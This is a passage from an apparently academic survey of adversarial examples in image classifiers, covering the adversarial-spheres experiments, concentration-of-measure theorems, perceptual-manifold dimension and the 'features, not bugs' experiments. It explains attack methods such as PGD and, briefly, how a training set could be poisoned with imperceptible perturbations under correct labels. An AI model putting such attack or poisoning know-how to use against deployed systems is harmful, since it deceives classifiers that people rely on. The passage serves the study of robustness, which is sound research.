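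Because of the same averaging, a network can be very accurate without using much of its input. In 3,000 dimensions, a classifier that uses only half of the coordinates can have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units is too small to be perfect, because at least half of its coefficients must be zero. But after training, its estimated error rates were only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. A network may therefore need to be much larger to make no errors than to make very few.

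Such a classifier is easy to fool by hand. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes starting from a point on the outer sphere, shrinking the coordinates that the classifier uses until it classifies the point as inner, and then enlarging the ignored coordinates until the point is back on the outer sphere. The opposite attack starts from a point on the inner sphere and enlarges only the ignored coordinates, which moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's output.

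Training could even destroy a perfect solution. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with all its coefficients in the permitted range. It gave points on the inner sphere a 0.0016 probability of being on the outer one, and points on the outer sphere a probability of 0.9994. All its answers were right, but the loss was not quite zero, so training kept adjusting the coefficients to make correct answers more confident. The average loss on test points fell while the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. A few coefficients can leave the permitted range with practically no effect on the average loss, because almost every random point mixes all 500 coordinates.

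### Why rare errors lie close to almost every point

These experiments concern particular networks, but Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this dataset. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and let E be the set of those points. For a random point on the sphere, the average distance to the nearest point of E satisfies, in n dimensions,

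$$\text{average distance to the nearest error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the value that a standard normal variable stays below 99% of the time. The formal theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. The version here is the curve that the researchers compared with their experiments, and it is accurate when n is large.

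With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) has to rise to about 4.65, which requires an error rate near 2 in a million. Other error rates give these limits in 500 dimensions:

| Share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong | Greatest possible average distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
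| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Reducing the error rate ten-million-fold, from 1% to one in a billion, raises the limit less than threefold. The limit falls as the number of dimensions grows, and with an error rate of 1% in 50,000 dimensions it is 0.01.

The proof first finds the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from all other points. Expanding the error set E outwards by a distance r gives the set of all points that have an error within r, so the best arrangement is the one that grows most slowly as r increases. By the isoperimetric inequality, a classical result, that arrangement is a spherical cap, meaning all the points on one side of a flat cut through the sphere. If the same errors were split into scattered patches, each patch would spread in every direction and together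 they would soon reach most of the sphere, whereas a cap spreads only from its single edge.

In high dimensions, even a cap is close to almost every point on the sphere. A single coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies within about 0.1 of the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. A cap covering 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.104, from the equator. On an ordinary globe with radius 1, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends only 11.5 degrees from the pole, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 from its edge.

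A real network's errors could be closer to ordinary points than its error rate requires, so the researchers measured how close they were. They trained three networks: the quadratic one, the two-layer ReLU network, and an eight-layer ReLU network with more than 29 million parameters. They trained each on sets of several sizes, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At various stages of training, they estimated the error rate from 100,000 random points and the distance to the nearest error by running PGD from 100 points. All three networks followed the theoretical curve closely, so by this measure their errors were almost as far from ordinary points as their error rates allowed.

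This comparison was possible only while the networks still made enough errors to count. The fully trained ReLU network seems to have fallen short of the best arrangement. If its errors had formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, they would have covered about 3 in 100,000 points, and the test of 10 million points on the inner sphere would have found roughly 300 of them. It found none, so the network's error rate was much lower than such a cap would imply, and errors that rare could have been further away.

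Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, for the spheres, explaining why models are vulnerable comes down to explaining why they make any errors at all. The theorem partly supports this, because it shows that a classifier that errs on even a small share of the sphere must have errors near most points. It does not explain why those few errors remain after training, and its limit on the distance to the nearest error does not apply to a classifier with no errors.

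### Robust classifiers for the same spheres

A classifier without errors exists for this dataset. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that classifying points by whether their length exceeds 1.15 leaves no adversarial examples for any change smaller than 0.15, whether or not the altered point stays on its sphere. The spheres are therefore not inherently hard to classify robustly. But the person who writes this rule already knows that only length matters, while a learner has to discover this from examples.

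Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* that a different method can learn a robust classifier from a modest number of examples. The method uses the distances between points, which are very predictable in high dimensions. Two random points are about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and 1.64 if one is on each.

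The method links two points whenever they are closer than a threshold, about 1.49 for these spheres. Nearly all the inner points are then linked to one another, while the outer points have no links. A new point will either join the large group or remain isolated. The method turns this pattern into numbers by computing eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records all the links. These numbers are nearly constant within a tightly linked group, so a simple linear classifier can use them to separate the classes.

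A small attack does not alter the pattern, because moving a point by ε changes its distance to any other point by at most ε. Garg and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their method resists every change of up to one-eighth of the gap between the spheres, except on a share of points that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. This is compatible with the limit on the distance to the nearest error, which need not shrink when the error rate falls exponentially with the dimension, because Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) then grows about as fast as √n.

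The guarantee is limited. One-eighth of the gap is 0.0375, well below the 0.18 at which the attack typically found errors in the ReLU network, so the theorem does not show that the spectral method would withstand larger attacks than that network does. The theorem also describes what happens as the dimension grows, and in 500 dimensions the distances between inner points still vary by about 0.03 either way. That is nearly as much as the attack the method is meant to tolerate, so some links will be missing. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the distance between every pair of points. When Garg and colleagues tried it on 11,000 MNIST images, they attacked it only with adversarial examples made against another network, and they warned that stronger attacks might do more damage.

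Their result shows that correct examples of the two spheres contain enough information for robust classification in high dimensions, but the choice of method matters. Classifying each point by its nearest training example, which seems equally natural, fails on the outer sphere because a point there is usually closer to inner points (1.64) than to other outer ones (1.84). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, prove that the nearest-neighbour method is robust when training points cover the data densely enough. They describe the spheres in the original experiment as "under-sampled", and covering a sphere that densely in 500 dimensions would take impossibly many points.

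Głuch and Urbanke propose starting with an accurate classifier and randomly dividing the space into cells narrower than the gap between the classes. A new classifier then gives each cell the answer that the original most often gives for data there, so rare errors are outvoted. For the two spheres, however, the change that the new classifier is guaranteed to withstand shrinks in proportion to the dimension, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may be unsatisfactory when the original error rate is very low.

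There is also evidence that ordinary networks are poorly suited to this particular task. In an earlier experiment on two spheres, Nagarajan and Kolter stretched or shrank each training point so that it landed on the other sphere. The trained network misclassified every new point. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this failure to the bias of the output layer, a constant that the network adds to its score. In a ReLU network with no such constants, multiplying an input by 1.3 also multiplies the score by 1.3. The sign of the score, which determines the network's answer, stays the same. Such a network can therefore classify a point only by its direction, even though the correct label depends only on its length.

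With a larger output bias or more training points, the network classified all the stretched and shrunken points correctly. Bachmann and colleagues concluded that the failure was specific to data in which only length matters and does not directly apply to other datasets. These changes address jumps from one sphere to the other, but Bachmann and colleagues did not test them against small movements along a single sphere, so they may not remove the errors Gilmer and colleagues found.

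### How far the result applies to images

A sphere looks the same in every direction, whereas real images vary far more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST to check how much this difference matters. If images obeyed a limit as strict as the one for spheres, any region containing 1% of the digits would be close to most of the others. They constructed a counterexample by placing a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of the training images fell beyond it. The region beyond the boundary also contained 1% of the test images, and the average ℓ2 distance to it was 6.59.

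An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had its nearest errors only 1.3 away on average. For an adversarially trained network with a 1.4% error rate, the estimate was 5.0, although attacks may have missed nearer errors. So the geometry of MNIST does not prevent a network with an ordinary error rate from being about five times as robust as the ordinary convolutional network. However, the region is artificial, and no known training method confines a network's errors to it.

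The best boundary also depends on how distance is measured. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for two concentric spheres, the boundary that best resists ℓ∞ attacks differs from the one that best resists ℓ2 attacks. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, by their formula, the best ℓ∞ boundary is only about 0.033 from the inner sphere at some points, compared with 0.15 for the best ℓ2 boundary.

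They also stress a source of adversarial examples that the attack along the sphere leaves out. Real data may occupy a low-dimensional surface inside a space with many more dimensions, like a thin sheet of paper in a large room. A classifier can be right everywhere on that surface and wrong just beside it, and every extra dimension gives the attacker another direction for moving off the surface. Each sphere in the experiment has only one fewer dimension than the space around it, so there is one such direction at each point, while for images there may be thousands.

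Theorems for other distributions give different limits, depending on how spread out the data is. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives examples on a sphere in which a robust classifier exists because each class occupies only a small region. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the limit for spheres as a warning about high-dimensional geometry that probably does not, by itself, explain adversarial examples in practice.

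## Do high-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The limit for the two spheres is one instance of a general property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Several groups have used it to prove that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier has adversarial examples. Photographs do not seem to be one of those kinds, yet networks trained on larger photographs can be fooled by smaller changes to each pixel.

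### Concentration of measure

Suppose someone records 10,000 fair coin tosses as a string of 0s and 1s. The number of 1s averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so 99% of strings contain no more than about 5,117. About half of all strings contain 5,000 or fewer. Flipping at most 117 of the 10,000 bits is therefore enough to move 99% of strings into that half.

No other set containing half of the strings is harder to reach. By an isoperimetric inequality like the one for spheres, the set that grows most slowly consists of all strings within a certain number of flips of one particular string, here the string of 10,000 zeros. The general definition uses a function α. For a distance b, α(b) is the largest share of the probability μ that can lie further than b from a set A holding at least half of it:

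$$\alpha(b)=\sup\{\,1-\mu(A_b)\;:\;\mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\,\}$$

Here A_b is the set of all points within b of A. A space is concentrated if α(b) is close to zero even for values of b that are small compared with the size of the space.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) analyzes classifiers of random n-bit strings. If a classifier errs on 1% of strings, an attacker can raise that to half by flipping up to about 1.17√n bits per string, and to 99% by flipping up to about 2.34√n. The larger number is 7.4% of the bits in a 1,000-bit string, but only 0.74% in a 100,000-bit string.

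*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018), by the same three researchers, extends the result to every concentrated space. Suppose a classifier errs on a set E that holds 1% of the probability. Choose a distance b so that α(b) is below 1%, which means that more than 99% of the probability lies within b of any set holding at least half of it. If the points within b of E held less than half of the probability, the remaining points would hold more than half, so more than 99% would lie within b of them. This is impossible, because E holds 1% and none of its points are that close to them. The points within b of E therefore hold at least half of the probability, and applying concentration again shows that more than 99% lies within 2b of E.

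For any input made of n independent parts, the number of changes an attacker needs grows only as √n. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find these changes in time that grows only polynomially with n. But the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, since neighbouring ones usually have similar colours.

### A changed answer or a wrong one

These proofs need a classifier that already makes some errors, because the attacker moves inputs into the region the classifier gets wrong. Other theorems count an attack as successful if the classifier changes its answer. Diochnos and colleagues showed that the choice of definition can greatly alter the conclusion.

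Suppose a classifier can tell perfectly whether a 10,000-bit string contains more than 5,000 ones. For 99% of strings, flipping about 130 bits or fewer is enough to change its answer. The classifier is therefore extremely fragile by the changed-answer definition, but it has no adversarial examples by the wrong-answer definition, because its answer changes only when the correct answer does.

The definitions agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the perturbation budget is too small to change the correct label. A theorem about all classifiers on an abstract space can't assume this, so a proof that every classifier will change its answer doesn't necessarily show that every classifier will make a mistake.

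### Theorems for cubes and image generators

An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider classes whose images are spread over this cube with limited density. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1. If the classifier assigns that class to no more than half of the cube, then a random image from it is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

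$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but the original proof gives π. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

The proof considers a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, so points assigned to other classes fill at least half. Nearly all of the cube is within ε of those points. If the class's probability density is limited, little of its probability can fall in the tiny volume that remains, so most of its images are within ε of a point that the classifier assigns to another class.

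Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so that U = 10. With ε = 1, at least 93% of images are misclassified or have adversarial examples. Spread evenly over an image of CIFAR-10's size, a change of that size shifts each value by less than five brightness steps. The limit applies even to a perfect classifier, because Shafahi and colleagues compare its answer with the original image's label, even if the altered image truly belongs to a neighbouring class.

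The choice of norm matters a great deal. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when U = 1, so it doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples exist. Some classifiers are hard to fool within this budget. For example, if a classifier checks only whether the first pixel value exceeds 0.5, a change of 8/255 can alter its answer on just 6% of uniformly distributed images.

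*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that images come from a generator, which turns a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution, into an image. The generator must be smooth, meaning that moving the list by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. An attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's answer. If the classifier puts no more than half of the images in any one class, at least 83% of images are within a distance of 2L of an image that it classifies differently.

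Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's length when d = 100, but 2% when d = 10,000. To explain transfer, they argue that if two classifiers rarely disagree, many small changes must alter the answers of both.

| Theorem | Data | What the attacker must achieve | Is a perfect classifier exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
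| Gilmer and colleagues | Points on a sphere | A wrong answer | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | A wrong answer | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes of limited density in a cube | An answer other than the original's correct label | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a smooth generator | A changed answer | No |

### Do natural images meet the conditions?

Shafahi and colleagues themselves showed that the number of dimensions alone does not determine whether adversarial examples are unavoidable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best classifier grows in proportion to the image's width, so the change per pixel stays the same. Enlarging the images adds dimensions but also packs the images more densely within the cube, and the two effects cancel.

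Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have almost the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute much of the difference to CIFAR-10's greater variety, which spreads its images more widely. Since the limit depends on the data, the budget and the norm, they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

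How widely photographs are spread also affects whether a robust classifier can exist. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* proved that one can exist only if at least one class puts nearly all its probability into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. A robust classifier is guaranteed only if the classes are also well separated.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the condition on volume with photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten AI image generators. For each class, they found the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most. They expressed the box's volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller box. At 32 × 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80 for the seed classes, and a box with that λ fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. At 96 × 96 pixels, λ averaged 2.91.

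A class packed into such a small box must have an enormous density, which makes the cube theorem useless. With λ = 0.80, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change each value by about half its full range, which is enough to turn any image grey. The attacks in the same study changed values by only about a hundredth of the range, and often much less.

The volume estimates are rough. Each seed class had only 300 original images, so the researchers made at least 30,000 from them by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing. A real class may well fill a larger box. But the theorem applies to attacks of the usual size only if λ is below about 0.001, and the lowest value for any class at 32 × 32 pixels was 0.66. The estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much.

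Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with real networks by training a generator on CIFAR-10 with d = 100. The theorem implied that any classifier could be fooled on at least a quarter of the images by changes of up to 10% of an image's length. Changes of 0.02% were enough to fool an ordinary network on the same share of images, and changes of 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. The theorem allows a classifier about 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network, though Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of the limit is too high.

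These figures support an objection that Ilyas and colleagues raise in their reply to Nakkiran's article: theories based on concentration of measure can't fully explain what researchers see in practice. A limit on all classifiers does not explain why one network is ten times as robust as another on the same images.

Fawzi and colleagues' result applies to every way of sorting images into classes, including human vision. If photographs came from a smooth generator with a very large d, tiny changes would be enough to alter what people see. The changes needed seem to be much larger, so Fawzi and colleagues infer that such a generator can't be a good model of photographs. With d = 100, the limit on robustness is loose enough to be consistent with human vision.

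However, the evidence about people is weaker than it looks. An attacker can compute the gradient of a network's loss but not of a person's, so nobody has searched for the changes most likely to fool a person. Diochnos and colleagues mention work on altered images that may fool people who have little time to look. The theorems about wrong answers also don't apply to human vision if researchers define the correct label as whatever people see, because people then can't make errors.

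### Robustness at higher resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues next measured how robustness changes with image size. Earlier comparisons had mostly used datasets that differed in subject as well as size, but this team shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across and trained separate networks at each size. They trained 192 networks in all, using four network designs, each with ordinary training, adversarial training and two defences that clean up the image first.

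They attacked every network with a version of PGD that looks for the smallest successful change, and recorded the mean squared change enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their figures for the most robust network at each size into brightness steps of 1/255 and into total ℓ2 length.

| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
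|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.1 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Fooling the networks on the larger images took a squared change per value about 6 to 23 times smaller. The total length of the change still grew, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. If the larger images had merely repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, fooling the most robust possible network would have taken a change 6.25 times as long. The networks therefore became more fragile when measured by change per value, which is the measure that matters to someone looking at the picture.

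Forcing the network to give a particular wrong answer was not much harder than forcing any wrong answer. On average, it took a squared change 2.2 to 3.9 times as large. The study also extends the cube theorem to attacks that target a particular answer, but the extension assumes the same limit on density, which these images do not appear to meet.

So fragility rose with dimension even though the theorems that predict this do not apply. Larger photographs contain fine detail that the smaller versions lack, and a network may come to depend on it. Training may also work less well when images have more pixels. In the experiments on enlarged MNIST digits, ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool as the images grew, although the best achievable robustness per pixel did not change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, the images or the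 design of the networks.

### How many images does a network call a cat?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the dimension that matters is that of a network's perceptual manifold for a class, rather than that of the input or the data. This manifold is the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They reason that if it extends in almost every direction, any image will be close to it.

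To sample the set for "cat", they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in "cat", keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop once confidence passes 90%, then repeat the process from new noise, up to a million times.

They measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it equals

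$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

Samples that vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others score exactly k. If one direction dominates, the score is close to 1.

Salvatore and colleagues applied this to RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which has 0% robust accuracy. Its samples for each class scored about 3,060 out of 3,072, whereas real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class scored about 10. On ImageNet, an ordinary network scored more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. A different estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

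The starting noise accounts for much of the score of 3,060. A million images of pure noise would score about 3,063, and the search stops changing each one once the network is confident. Every sample belongs to the network's "cat" set, so the score shows that the set includes images scattered in almost every direction. It doesn't measure how much of the cube the set fills, because even a very thin set can extend in thousands of directions. The comparison with people is also uneven, since CIFAR-10's cat photographs are only some of the images that a person would recognise as a cat.

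As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They searched for images that scored at least 0.6 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and for a meaningless string of letters. In both cases, the samples looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000, so the high dimension does not depend on the text having a meaning. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a vague description, so these sets leave out most real pictures of the things described.

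### What the dimension can explain

The link between dimension and fragility rests partly on a derivation, which treats the network's set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a cube of D dimensions. Each coordinate of a random image differs from that of the ellipsoid's centre by an average squared amount of 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, nothing reduces this difference. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid's typical radius R makes up for some or all of it. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is therefore about

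$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\!\Big(0,\;\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2$$

The first term is exact, and the second is calculated as if the ellipsoid were a sphere. For CIFAR-10, where D = 3,072, a 10-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 510. Salvatore and colleagues choose radii between 6 and 30 and report a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, but their formula gives about 11.

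By either figure, the derivation does not account for real attacks. The largest change allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has a squared length of 3.0, so an attack usually could not reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. The model explains why more dimensions should bring the set closer, but a network's actual set must be closer than the model predicts, and it may not resemble an ellipsoid.

The rest of the evidence is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and the search had to move further from noise to reach them. The most robust networks' sets had participation ratios of about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios between 80 and 140, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer. Samples from less robust networks looked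 like noise.

The relationship is loose. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, but its class scores ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and the highest was close to the scores of the network with no robustness. Evidently, a network can become much more robust while some of these sets still extend in nearly every direction.

The sampling method also produces part of the correlation. If a small change to noise makes a network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and score close to the maximum, whereas a longer search gives them more chance to acquire common features, which lowers the score. A fragile network's answers change after small movements, so the high dimension may be a result of fragility rather than its cause. To find out which, researchers would need to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets and then attack them, but nobody had trained any of the 18 networks with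 that aim.

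## Do models rely on patterns that are correct but fragile?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that many adversarial examples arise from patterns the model has learned correctly. Explanations based on wrong labels, rare errors or high-dimensional geometry instead attribute them to something the model has learned badly. On this paper's account, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label, in new images as well as in the training set. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network uses these patterns along with obvious features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then reverse the faint patterns with a change too small to see. If this is right, correcting labels and removing other errors would not fix the weakness, because the patterns are part of the data distribution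 itself.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho\qquad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

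It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\qquad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying unaltered images, but an attacker can alter the images so that, on average, the feature points to the wrong class.

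A made-up example shows how such a feature can arise in flawless data. Suppose that 25 values in one corner of a CIFAR-10-sized image average 0.1 above mid-grey in one class and 0.1 below it in the other, with independent normal variation of standard deviation 0.25. Another 3,000 values carry a much fainter signal. Each is 0.01 above or below mid-grey, following a fixed pattern in one class and the opposite pattern in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding up the values in each group, with signs that match the pattern, gives two features:

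| | Corner patch (25 values) | Faint pattern (3,000 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 97.7% | over 99.99999% |
| Average of y f(x) on unaltered images | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| The same average after an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 | 0.61 | −2.10 |

The faint pattern is the better predictor of the label, and about 88% of the most accurate linear classifier's typical score comes from it. But the attacker can change each value by 0.031, three times the pattern's strength, which is enough to replace it with its opposite. As in the linear explanation, many tiny aligned changes add up. Ordinary images lie close to the boundary because the signal that separates the classes is tiny in each value.

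Ilyas and colleagues analysed a more general case, in which the inputs of both classes are normally distributed. The most accurate classifier gives a direction more weight if the inputs vary little along it, even when the class averages are close together, so a small step in that direction changes the score a lot. They proved that, for a simplified attacker and a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data varies equally in every direction. Giving such a direction a large weight is justified here because it does help to tell the classes apart, whereas Tanay and Griffin, in their work on boundary tilting, attribute such weights to overfitting.

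Nakkiran considers the formal definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. Take any robust feature and add a function that is zero on all real images but changes sharply right next to them. The sum predicts the label as well as the original feature, but a small change to the image can reverse the prediction. It therefore qualifies as a useful non-robust feature, even though only its robust part is useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such constructions. They reply that a network could not learn to classify ordinary images from these constructed features alone, whereas networks in their experiments did learn to do so from non-robust features.

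### A dataset that makes ordinary training robust

In one experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and then train a network in the ordinary way. They could not list the features in a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that it relies mainly on robust ones. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its last layer but one turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), on which its answer depends.
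2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, regardless of its class.
3. Alter this second image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent until its list of numbers is close to g(x), and give the result the label y.
4. Train a new network on these images with ordinary training, and test it on the original, unmodified test images.

Because the starting image is random, whatever the robust network ignores in it has no connection with the label y. The new dataset should therefore contain only the patterns that the robust network uses. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

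| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can thus produce a fairly robust network from the right images, which suggests that the original images contribute to the weakness. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the filtered images, which is evidence that the images didn't just encode that network's weights. The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of this gap comes from the difference between filtered and ordinary images, since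 the new network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 was 62.49% on unseen filtered test images.

These tests used PGD and one other gradient attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the dataset and used AutoAttack. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.93%, not far below the original 21.85%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it was 12.37% in one test and 3.52% in another, and choices such as data augmentation made a large difference. The ℓ∞ budget allows larger changes, because a change of 4/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 0.87. So training on these images gives a model some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does.

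### Images that look mislabelled

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features alone are enough for classification. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a wrong class t and used PGD to find a change, of ℓ2 length at most 0.5, that made the network classify the image as t. They then relabelled the altered image as t. To a person, the resulting dataset looks full of mistakes, such as a clear picture of a cat labelled "deer", because only the tiny perturbation connects each image to its new label.

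They then trained a fresh network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels. In one version of the dataset they chose t at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They ran the same tests on a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet test images (nine groups) |
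|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, always answering "dog" would score about 58%, because 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups are dogs. The ImageNet figures therefore need more careful interpretation.

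The result is surprising because the second network's training data contained no deer labelled "deer" except by chance. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, they would not have helped the second recognise real deer, so they must have contained some pattern that real deer also have.

Choosing t at random leaves another possible explanation for the accuracy. The perturbation may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and since the other visible features no longer predict the label, even this slight change could help the network. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that such leakage can account for a small amount of the accuracy. Moving every image to the next class rules out this explanation. The visible features then predict the new label very well, but a network that relied on them would call every ordinary cat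 a deer. The newly trained network gave that shifted answer on only 16.2% of test images and the correct answer on 43.7%, so the invisible patterns had mostly outweighed the visible ones.

The result reversed when the researchers made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network. A change of 0.5 rarely alters that network's answer, so the perturbations carried little information about the target class. A fresh network trained on those images gave the shifted answer on 65.5% of test images and the correct answer on 5.8%.

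Nakkiran applied the same reasoning to training data. If someone perturbs every cat image slightly towards "deer" but keeps the correct label "cat", a network trained on these images will learn to associate the faint deer pattern with "cat", and will misclassify many real deer as cats. An attacker could therefore spoil a training set in which every label is correct and every image looks unaltered.

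### Shared features and transfer

Useful but fragile patterns in the data would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. Different samples from the same distribution contain many of the same patterns, so two networks trained on them are likely to learn many of the same fragile ones. A perturbation that reverses a shared pattern will mislead both networks. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

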